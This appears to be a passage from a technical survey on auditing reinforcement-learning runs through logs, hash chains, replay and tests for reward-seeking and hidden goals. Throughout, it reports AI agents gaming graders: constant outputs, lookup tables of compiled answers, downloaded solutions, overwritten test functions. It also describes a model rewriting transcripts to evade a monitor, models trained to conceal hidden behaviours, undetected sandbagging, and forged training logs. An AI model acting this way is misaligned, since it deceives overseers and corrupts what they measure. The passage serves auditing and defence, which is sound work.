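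The cluster check was well suited to catching agents that gave the same answer to every input. In one environment, the agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Printing "error" for every input earned 28.74 points, three-quarters of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. A histogram would have shown a tall spike at 28.74 that the average reward would not have revealed.

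Reconstructing the best sessions revealed a more elaborate case. Agents had to write a C compiler, and to catch memorised answers, the environment tested it on copies of public programs in which only the variable names and spacing had been changed. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public programs, stored the results in a table, and looked them up in a way that ignored names and spacing. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. Further alterations, such as adding redundant parentheses, made the table fail on 98.6 per cent of programs, but Zarov and colleagues consider freshly generated programs the only complete fix.

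When a team blocked one shortcut, agents often found another. In a software repair environment, the correct solution was available in the project's version history. After the team removed it, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or the solution from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The team then restricted which sites and files the agents could reach. An auditor should therefore check for shortcuts again after each fix.

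The policy may also learn to evade the detector. Anthropic tested this by letting Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks up to 50 times each, with access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40 per cent of the hacks then fell below the threshold for a severe warning. Anthropic does not train directly against its monitors, and regards this test as unrealistically hard. But if developers added a monitor's score to the reward, training would push the policy towards the same kind of evasion.

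Some of the Avalon-M1 faults involved no cheating. When a technical failure ended a session, some environments returned a score of zero, although the code could safely have retried or discarded the session. In training, that zero counted as poor performance by the agents. Such failures can also be more common with certain kinds of behaviour. If long computations crash more often, for example, the false zeros discourage them even when they would have produced the right answer.

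The repairs sometimes caused new faults. In 23 environments, the team had to fix problems such as new safeguards that blocked honest work, or results that the grader or an output limit had hidden. They learned to measure a safeguard's effect on real rollouts and to make any block reversible.

Many of the 305 fixes also changed the training objective. The C compiler repair changed what the reward function favoured from a table of stored answers to a working compiler, although the task's name stayed the same. The counts of faulty environments don't measure how much each fault affected training, because the team counted each environment once, whether its fault affected one session or thousands.

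Zarov and colleagues found many types of fault in rollouts before they found them in code, and concluded that the policy's behavior revealed faults more thoroughly than their other checks did. This method works when a fault changes what agents do or how they score. Their session records contained what the environments returned, but the fault at Anthropic and OpenAI was in what the graders received, which included the models' reasoning. Adding each grader's exact input to the records would let the same audit rounds check for both kinds of fault.

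## 2026: run records that can be checked and replayed

Zarov and colleagues could trace faults to their causes because they kept detailed records of each session. An auditor who wants to recompute the rewards for a step also needs the scoring code, settings and exact inputs from that step. Several tools from 2026 help developers save this information, and some let outsiders check whether anyone has altered it.

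### What a log has to contain

With a complete log, someone who has never met the developers could pick a rollout from any step and compute the reward that the code gave it. To make that possible, developers have to save information at several points:

| When | What to save |
|---|---|
| At the start | All settings, random seeds, software and hardware versions, and copies and hashes of the grader code, judging prompts, reward models and parsers |
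| At every step | Reward weights, discount, KL coefficient and any learned settings, plus the number of tasks of each type in the batch |
| For every rollout | The prompt, the full answer, the grader's exact input, each component of the reward, and the versions of the policy, grader and parser |
| At every change | The old and new values, the cause, the author, the time and the reason |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, so an auditor can tell whether the grader in the archive matches the one named in the log. Nobody can recover a grader from its hash, so developers have to keep the file too.

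Parsers are easy to forget, but an edit to one can change rewards even when the grader stays the same, because the parser extracts the final answer from the model's text before the grader scores it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends saving the parser version, the reward version and the full text of the answer with every logged rollout, so that anyone can later run a new parser on old answers. The advice comes from runs on one or a few processors, but it applies equally to large runs.

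Verma also logs each component of the reward separately. In one project, a language model learned to search for information and earned points for correct answers, for relying on what it had found and for keeping costs low. The total reward looked good while the share of exactly correct answers fell, because the model was earning points on the other two components. An auditor who saw only the totals could not have told which component was rising.

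Some settings change the objective without looking like part of it. One is the method of averaging over tokens, which Verma includes in the file attached to every checkpoint. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900. If the code averages over all the tokens, the long answer gets 90 per cent of the weight in the update. If it averages within each answer first, each answer gets half. Developers could describe runs using either method as GRPO with the same reward.

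The following record describes a single change, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change number | 41 |
| Requested | 14 May, 16:02, by the engineer responsible for mathematics tasks |
| Approved | 14 May, 16:20, by a second engineer |
| Applied | 14 May, 16:31, before step 8,413 |
| Part of the objective | Answer parser for mathematics tasks |
| Old version | 6 (hash 9c41e2…) |
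| New version | 7 (hash e07b5a…) |
| Cause | Manual edit after a routine check of rollouts |
| Reason | Version 6 marked "1,250" wrong when the solution was "1250" |
| Effect on 400 stored answers | 22 changed from wrong to right, none from right to wrong |
| Rollouts in progress | 310 begun before the change, scored with version 7 |

The new parser raises the average reward on the stored answers by 22/400, or 0.055. A graph of the reward on mathematics tasks would probably jump by about that much at step 8,413, and an auditor with this record would know that the policy had not suddenly improved. Without the last row, the auditor might assume that version 6 had scored every rollout begun before the change, and calculate the wrong reward for some of those 310.

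### What tools save by default

Developers who rely on default settings usually get less than this. According to Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, the AI company's training software saves the configuration and any uncommitted code changes at the start, average measurements at every iteration, and a summary of the rewards for every rollout. But unless the user raises the limit, it logs the full prompts, answers and grading details for only four groups of rollouts per iteration. In a run like Xiaomi's, with 1,568 groups per step, that would be about 0.25% of the groups.

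Four groups per step may be enough to estimate how a new grader changes the average score. With 16 answers in each group, 25 steps provide 1,600 answers to rescore. But an auditor could not recompute any update, because the code used all the groups, and the sample could easily miss a rare fault. The code changes were also saved at the start of training, so they leave out any later edit to a grader.

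Verma accepts logging only a sample of training rollouts when there are too many to store. For an audit, the sample should be random, and the record of each sampled rollout should include the grader's exact input. Otherwise, the auditor could not check for the kind of fault that affected Anthropic and OpenAI.

Other records cover the settings well but leave out the model. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that switches between three presets while a language model trains. The presets differ in their KL coefficients (0.30, 0.15 and 0.05), clipping bounds and number of verifier calls. The software logs each decision in an append-only file, and the team keeps the configuration, the code version and a flag for uncommitted edits. The evidence bundle deliberately excludes checkpoints and model weights, so an outsider could use it to find out which preset applied at a given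 point but not to repeat an update.

### A journal for changes to a live run

Changing a run in progress usually means editing code written for that one experiment, so whether the change leaves a trace depends on who makes it. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training 2*, present open-source software that gives people and automatic controllers one common way to make changes:

1. Before training, developers declare which settings may change. Each has a data type, a description and, if they wish, a permitted range.
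2. A person, a script or a language model submits a request. The request includes its source, an identifier and the time, and waits in a queue.
3. When training reaches a control point chosen by the developers, the code takes the requests one at a time and applies or rejects them.
4. The code writes each result to a journal before the next training step. The journal also holds measurements, checkpoints and the controllers' plans, all numbered in order.

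A change can take effect later than it was requested, and an auditor needs to know when it took effect to match it with a training step. The applied value can also differ from the requested one, because the software moves numbers outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. If developers had capped a KL coefficient at 0.05 and someone requested 0.5, training would continue with 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning example uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. GPT-5.5 was the controller and could adjust the clipping, some policy settings and the puzzle difficulty every 10 iterations. Puzzle difficulty is part of the task mix, so the journal records a changing objective. The experiment had eight rounds of 100 iterations, each with a new model. Without GPT-5.5, the best accuracy on the hardest puzzles was 3.2 per cent.

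In one later round, training started with the hardest puzzles and stalled at 15.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 wrote that the next attempt should use wider clipping bounds and explore more at the beginning. The next two rounds did so, spent longer on medium-difficulty puzzles, and reached 20.8 and 23.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues caution that these are not controlled comparisons, so the changes may not have caused the improvement. But an auditor can check in the journal whether the next round followed GPT-5.5's proposal.

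The software pauses training while the language model responds, and it cannot yet handle a response that arrives after training has moved on. Developers have to write their own checks for custom actions, and a change within the permitted range can still be unsafe. For high-stakes use, Zhang and colleagues recommend requiring approval and planning how to undo changes.

The journal also records only changes submitted through it. An engineer could stop the run, edit the grader's code and restart without submitting a request. To catch this, the training code could hash the grader at every control point, compare the result with the hash in the latest change record, and pause the run if they differ.

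### What a hash chain can prove

Someone could still edit the journal after an incident. A hash chain makes such edits detectable, because the hash of each entry covers both its own contents and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces before hashing them. Changing entry 500 changes its hash and every hash after it.

This protection adds very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports tests of a small recording library in which each entry took about 22 millionths of a second and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. However, a person who controls the storage can change entry 500 and recalculate all the later hashes. Nakrani suggests regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere that person cannot alter. If developers sent it to an outside auditor every evening, they could not rewrite the previous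 day's entries without the auditor finding a mismatch.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, used a hash chain to record reinforcement learning runs. The log contains every environment step and, for every update, hashes of the gradient and of the policy before and after. Liu then replayed the recorded actions in the simulator from the same starting seeds, and all of the roughly 2.9 million steps matched the log exactly. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log, the verification program rejected the copy at that entry.

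These were small experiments by a single author, with eight agents on each of two standard control tasks and one hardware and software configuration. They still exposed a practical problem with an early version of the log, which hashed an annotation that had no effect on training, so identical updates could have different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the information that affected the update.

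Liu also states the limits of this evidence. Replaying the actions verifies the recorded steps but does not recover the policy's weights over time, the gradients or the optimiser's state. An intact chain does not show that the record is accurate, because the chain protects whatever the code wrote, true or false.

Suppose the code applies a safety weight of 0.1 but logs it as 0.3. A rollout that scores 0.6 for quality and 0.5 for safety receives a reward of 0.65, but the logged weight would give 0.75. If the log contains the true total, an auditor can find the discrepancy by recomputing it. If the log also gives the total as 0.75, the log is internally consistent, and the auditor has to check whether training on the logged rewards produces the next checkpoint.

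### Checking that the log produced the model

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way to check a training log by repeating parts of the run. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, the settings and a record of the data used at each step. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k training steps and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The log passes if the distance between the two is below a tolerance δ, which allows for small numerical differences between computers.

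The tolerance also leaves room for cheating. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) discusses an attack by someone who has the finished model and its training data but no record of the steps in between. The attacker invents a series of checkpoints leading to the model, each within the tolerance of the next, and alters the data so that training on it barely changes the weights. Earlier researchers had demonstrated this with k = 100 and δ = 0.1, which allows a model to differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps. The attack failed when Fang and colleagues made both numbers ten times smaller, but they also devised attacks that worked across different settings and needed much less computation than earlier ones.

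To save computing time, the verifier checks only the largest updates, assuming that false logs contain unusually large ones. Fang and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows this can steer the verifier towards updates of the attacker's choice.

A log that passes a check may still list the wrong data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that different training examples can sometimes produce almost identical updates. In a reinforcement learning run, a developer might exploit this by replacing embarrassing rollouts in the log with harmless ones.

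*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. In one method, the developer commits to the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient seed later. Another relies on the fact that models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the data logged for the preceding steps. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught all the attacks known from earlier work on proof-of-learning.

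Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the policy produces its own training data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that saving enough to repeat a run is especially difficult when the reward model is also learned. An auditor can simplify the task by starting from stored rollouts instead of generating the text again. Running the saved grader on them gives the rewards, which together with a full checkpoint are enough to repeat the update. The auditor can also calculate how likely the saved policy was to write the stored text. A very low probability would suggest that the rollouts came from somewhere else.

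### Sealed records and random checks

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) avoids the need for a tolerance by making the replay exact. In its setting, a client pays a provider to fine-tune a language model. The provider records every step, regularly saves the full training state and then seals the record. The auditor draws random steps to check only after the record is sealed, so the provider can't know in advance which steps it must carry out honestly. For each one, the auditor restarts from the nearest earlier saved state and replays training up to that step.

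Replaying a run requires more than the saved model. Xia and colleagues' checkpoints also contain the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. To replay a reinforcement learning run whose objective changes, developers would also have to save the objective's state, such as the latest KL coefficient, the weights of a learned objective or the internal memory that Luo found in Disco103.

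In separate tests, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used a fixed dataset and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. The tests show that exact replay is possible for language models, but they didn't include generating or scoring rollouts.

The number of checks determines how likely the auditor is to catch a false step. If f of N steps are false and the auditor samples s steps, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

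1 − C(N − f, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance is 5 per cent for one false step, 23 per cent for five and 41 per cent for ten. To have a 90 per cent chance of selecting one of five false steps, the auditor would need to sample 74. The real chance of detection can be higher, because replaying from a checkpoint also covers the steps before the selected one.

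Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the work by checking steps with unusual losses or update sizes more often. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, these steps included 9 of 15 with altered learning rates, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. With a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests with altered learning rates. When all the skipped updates fell outside the unusual group, the audit took 38 per cent longer than with uniform sampling. The researchers did not test altered rewards. A changed reward weight could easily produce updates of ordinary size, so an auditor looking for such a change should keep a large share of the checks random.

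### Why the same calculation can give different results

Exact replay depends on details that developers can normally ignore, such as the order in which a computer adds numbers. The order can affect the result because computers round numbers, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first, then adding 1, gives 1. When a language model generates text, the order often depends on the batch size, which changes with the number of requests the server is handling. Special routines can remove much of this variation if the hardware and software stay the same.

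*Hawkeye* (2026) notes that different processors, or different execution schedules on one processor, can also give different results. These small discrepancies can accumulate until a repeated run produces a model that behaves differently. Rollouts are particularly sensitive because if rounding changes one token early in an answer, the rest may be completely different. This is another reason to store rollouts instead of regenerating them later.

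According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers can make training repeatable on a given platform and software release by controlling the random seeds and choosing deterministic settings. Identical results are generally not guaranteed on another type of processor or with another software version. An auditor may therefore need access to the original type of processor, perhaps years later.

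In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue that nobody can reproduce trained models bit for bit, so a checkpoint's hash reveals nothing about how the developer made it. Xia and colleagues' results show that exact reproduction is possible for carefully controlled fine-tuning. Even then, the hash only identifies the checkpoint, so an auditor has to replay the training to connect the checkpoint with the logged procedure.

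### Storage, and what happens between snapshots

The storage needed depends mainly on the kind of objective. If the code adjusts only γ and λ, saving both as 4-byte numbers at each of 100,000 steps takes 800 kilobytes. A learned objective with one million parameters takes 4 megabytes per copy at the same precision. Saving it at every step would take 400 gigabytes, while saving it at every thousandth step would take 400 megabytes.

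If a run saves a copy of the objective only every 1,000 steps, an auditor knows the objective at steps 41,000 and 42,000, but not at the 999 steps between them. It might have changed gradually or jumped at step 41,300. It might also have changed and then changed back, leaving the two copies nearly identical. Averaging the two copies' weights would not help, because the resulting network can behave differently from both.

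Developers can fill much of this gap by running the learned objective on the same 1,000 recorded situations at every step and saving one 4-byte output for each. This would take only another 400 megabytes over the whole run and would show when the objective's outputs for those situations changed, but not its outputs for others.

They could also save a 32-byte hash of the objective at every step, which adds up to 3.2 megabytes. If the snapshots contain the full training state and the replay is exact, an auditor can restart at step 41,000, continue to step 41,300 and compare hashes. A match confirms that the auditor has recovered the objective recorded at that step.

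For a large language model, the policy takes up far more space than the settings. Suppose a policy has 8 billion parameters, and developers save each parameter and the optimiser's two running averages for it at 4 bytes per number. One checkpoint takes 96 gigabytes, and 20 checkpoints over a run of 2,000 steps take about 1.9 terabytes. If each step produces 25,000 rollouts of 4,000 tokens, storing every token in 4 bytes takes 400 megabytes per step, or 800 gigabytes for the run. Standard compression reduced Liu's logs to about a fifth of their size, and a similar reduction would bring the rollouts down to 160 gigabytes. Developers who need to save space should therefore delete some checkpoints before deleting any rollouts, because an auditor can use the rollouts to recompute rewards at every step and may be unable to generate them again.

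## 2025 and 2026: testing what successive checkpoints have learned to pursue

An auditor who can replay a run and recompute every reward still has to find out what the model learned from those rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. As with the dog and the green coat, the rewards alone could not show which goal it had learned.

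A model's behaviour can also change direction while the objective stays fixed. In *Steering RL Training*, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, earned rewards for solving programming problems. A loophole in the environment let the model replace the function that tested its code. Before training, the model did or attempted this in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and by step 200 it was cheating on 79 per cent of evaluation problems. Late in some runs, it gave fewer correct answers and relied more on the loophole. The reward code never changed, so any measure of objective drift would have been zero.

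Several recent methods test for such changes directly. Some need only a model's answers, while others require permission to train copies of a checkpoint or read its internal activations.

### Measuring a change from answers alone

An outsider who can query two checkpoints can ask both the same questions. The answers will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed, because language models generate text partly at random. Kaplan therefore measured this noise before looking for drift in two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026).

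The test covers three dispositions, or stable tendencies. Thirty questions ask whether the model would decline resources or powers that its task doesn't require, and another 30 ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six paraphrases. A further 35 prompts are harmful requests the model should refuse. Another language model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers.

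Kaplan asked each model every question twice to measure the noise. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. The smallest drift the test would detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama or for Qwen without reasoning. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, since the judge accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability.

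Kaplan then created drift of known strength. He fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice alone.

The table shows the results for Qwen. Drift is in percentage points, and the last two columns give the share of new medical questions that received harmful advice.

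| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

An auditor who tested only with reasoning on would have passed the model whose training answers were 75 per cent harmful. With reasoning off, the same model gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, reduced the drop at the 75 per cent level from 21 points to 5.

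One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Kaplan also suggests that reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to take effect again. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model while it reasons, so the pattern could be quite different there. An auditor should still test the model with and without reasoning, because some users shorten the reasoning or switch it off.

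The auditor should also report each disposition separately. In a preliminary run, self-interest fell by about 18 points, but the average over seven dispositions fell by only 2.6, which was within the noise.

### Why changed wording need not mean changed goals

Another way to compare outputs is to measure how much the text itself has changed. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combines four such measures in a goal drift index. The index weights changes in meaning at 0.38, the statistical distribution of outputs at 0.29, structure at 0.21 and vocabulary at 0.12. A model stops its self-improvement cycle if the index exceeds 0.44.

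Structure and vocabulary make up a third of the index, and both can change even when what the model pursues does not. Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 1 and the index is their weighted sum. A model that adopts a new format might score 0.3 for meaning, 0.5 for distribution, 0.7 for structure and 0.6 for vocabulary. The index would be 0.48, high enough to stop the process.

The index can also stay low when something has gone wrong. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the index averaged 0.354 on questions about factual accuracy, although the software recorded 91 fabrications on those tasks. The evidence for the threshold is thin, since Sahoo and colleagues set it using 18 tasks with three cycles each. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent. The tests involved repeated improvement on individual tasks, so they don't show how the index would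 behave on checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why wording is especially free to change when the reward depends only on the final answer. For a prompt x with correct answer y, the expected reward is the probability of that answer, added up over every possible chain of thought z:

π(y|x) = Σ π(z|x) π(y|x, z)

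When reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, two ways of reasoning that reach the right answer equally often earn the same reward. A model could write "subtract 12 from 48" at one checkpoint and "48 drop dozen" at a later one while still trying to solve the same problem. Sullivan and Koller prove that this reward sets no upper limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does. Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty that many runs use to limit such drift.

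They also prove that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can achieve. This doesn't show that developers have to give up readable reasoning to get better answers, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. If people sometimes get a problem wrong and a model never does, the model's drift is infinite by this measure, even if it words its reasoning exactly as people do.

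Sullivan and Koller also report that separate runs with the same starting model and data developed different language habits. Two checkpoints could therefore differ in wording by chance. A word can also stay the same while its meaning changes. During the training of its o3 reasoning model, OpenAI found that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight from outside the scenario. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this.

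### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

An auditor who can train copies of a checkpoint can test for one particular goal, which is doing whatever the grader rewards. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two as follows:

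1. They generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on each set. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the style.

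If R is the share of solutions that use style f, the result is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The second party is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's preference might infer that users want the same thing. In early experiments with a single party, the change in behaviour was about the same whichever party the documents described.

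To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three models. But on three other evaluations, the model trained to please users appeared to slightly favor the grader, perhaps because it had learned its role less well than the other two.

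A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. These results matched Redwood's impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

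The team then tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused training, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The gap in favour of the grader grew clearly on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises.

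Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
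|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

For coding styles, Højmark and colleagues report gaps in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. In log-odds, the honesty gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

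The gap is more informative than the separate percentages, because the documents themselves changed the model's behaviour. Both early copies broke the promise far less often than the original checkpoint, perhaps because so many documents discussed honesty. A small gap is also hard to interpret, since a copy may fail to recall the documents while it works. These problems are less likely to explain why the gap grew. The team also considered whether later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents. But the evidence comes from a single run, and comparing its checkpoints can't separate the effect of further training from that of any changes to the reward during the run.

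### Signs of attention to graders

OpenAI also looked for reasoning about graders and oversight in the same part of o3's training. In tests of aligned behaviour, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although training had included no environments of that kind. More general reasoning about scoring and oversight also became more common on difficult engineering tasks. The increase also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

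More reasoning about graders did not always come with worse behaviour. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its survey answers, the model wrote more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

A drop in reasoning about graders is also hard to interpret. In the test involving falsified reports, such reasoning fell from 54.9 per cent of samples late in capabilities training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing about graders.

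Counting such remarks can also miss a change that the belief test detects. On evaluations designed by Højmark and colleagues, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but beliefs about the grader affected the late checkpoint's honesty much more.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can look for attention to graders that never appears in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, the activations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and the difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed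 its behaviour and lowered its reward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

Such readings also need a control. Kaplan tracked an internal direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen along this direction, and harmful advice added a further shift about half as large. For some traits, two runs with different random seeds differed by about 20 per cent of the full effect of harmful training. An auditor who compared only the first and last checkpoints could mistake an ordinary effect of training for a change of goal.

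### Searching for an objective nobody has named

In a blind audit, the investigators don't know which goal to look for. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit its rewards and conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. In a later exercise by other researchers, investigators who could study only outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

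Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model, made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct. The table gives its success rate with ordinary chat alone and with one added tool:

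| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| A helper model that writes the opening words of answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that prompts the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies plain text to continue | 58.0% |

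The best tools work without access to the weights but need control over the raw text the model receives, which ordinary chat products may not allow. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the agent had the target write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions. None of the tools for reading activations helped with this behaviour.

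Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Narrow fine-tuning of the kind used here tends to leave clear traces inside a model, so goals that develop over a long reinforcement learning run could be harder still to find.

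The agent often had relevant evidence but could not use it to guess the right behaviour. For a model that wrote code to fit specific test cases, the internal readings pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A log of objective changes would help an auditor make specific guesses. If the log showed that a grader accepted memorised test answers between steps 3,000 and 5,000, the auditor could test checkpoints from before and after that period for memorised answers.

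### Placing checkpoints around an objective change

Developers can check whether a logged change mattered by training a pair of branches, as in *RARE*, from a full checkpoint saved just before the change. One branch uses the new objective, and the control branch keeps the old one. Testing the model before and after the change is not enough, because the model would have kept learning even without it.

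If B is the share of test tasks in which the model shows a certain behaviour, then

B(new) − B(start) = [B(control) − B(start)] + [B(new) − B(control)]

The first bracket is the drift under the old objective, and the second is the effect of the change. Suppose a model breaks promises in 30 per cent of tests at the start, 41 per cent at the end of the control branch and 45 per cent at the end of the new branch. Of the 15-point increase, 11 points would have occurred without the change and 4 are due to it.

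The 4-point difference could still be due to chance. Suppose the developers train each branch three times with different random seeds, and results within each branch have a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.4 points, so the effect is less than two standard errors. Detecting a 4-point effect reliably would take about ten seeds per branch. Asking the models more questions would reduce the noise in each measurement, but not the variation between training runs.

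*Steering RL Training* compared three runs that had the loophole with three that did not. The cheating rate was 79 per cent with the loophole and almost zero without it, a difference large enough to be clear from fewer runs. Results varied more between runs when the paper tested possible remedies. With a penalty based on a cheating detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, one of three runs still learned to cheat, and the average rate was 15 per cent. An auditor who saw only one of the other two runs might have concluded that the penalty worked.

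The branches also have to be long enough for an effect to appear. RARE's 20-step branches were enough to show an effect on writing quality, but the Qwen model needed 80 to 100 steps to find its loophole. Running two 100-step branches with three seeds each takes 600 steps, or 30 per cent of a 2,000-step run, so this design suits only the largest changes. For smaller changes, developers could instead save checkpoints from before and after the change and test those.

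They should also save checkpoints at regular intervals, whether or not the objective has changed. Some behaviours develop under a fixed objective, and some faults are discovered only months later, as when Anthropic found that its reward code had received the chain of thought. Investigators would then need a checkpoint from before the fault began.

The auditor should use the same questions, judge and reasoning settings at every checkpoint. Small technical differences matter too. In Kaplan's study, readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect.

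### When a model recognises the test

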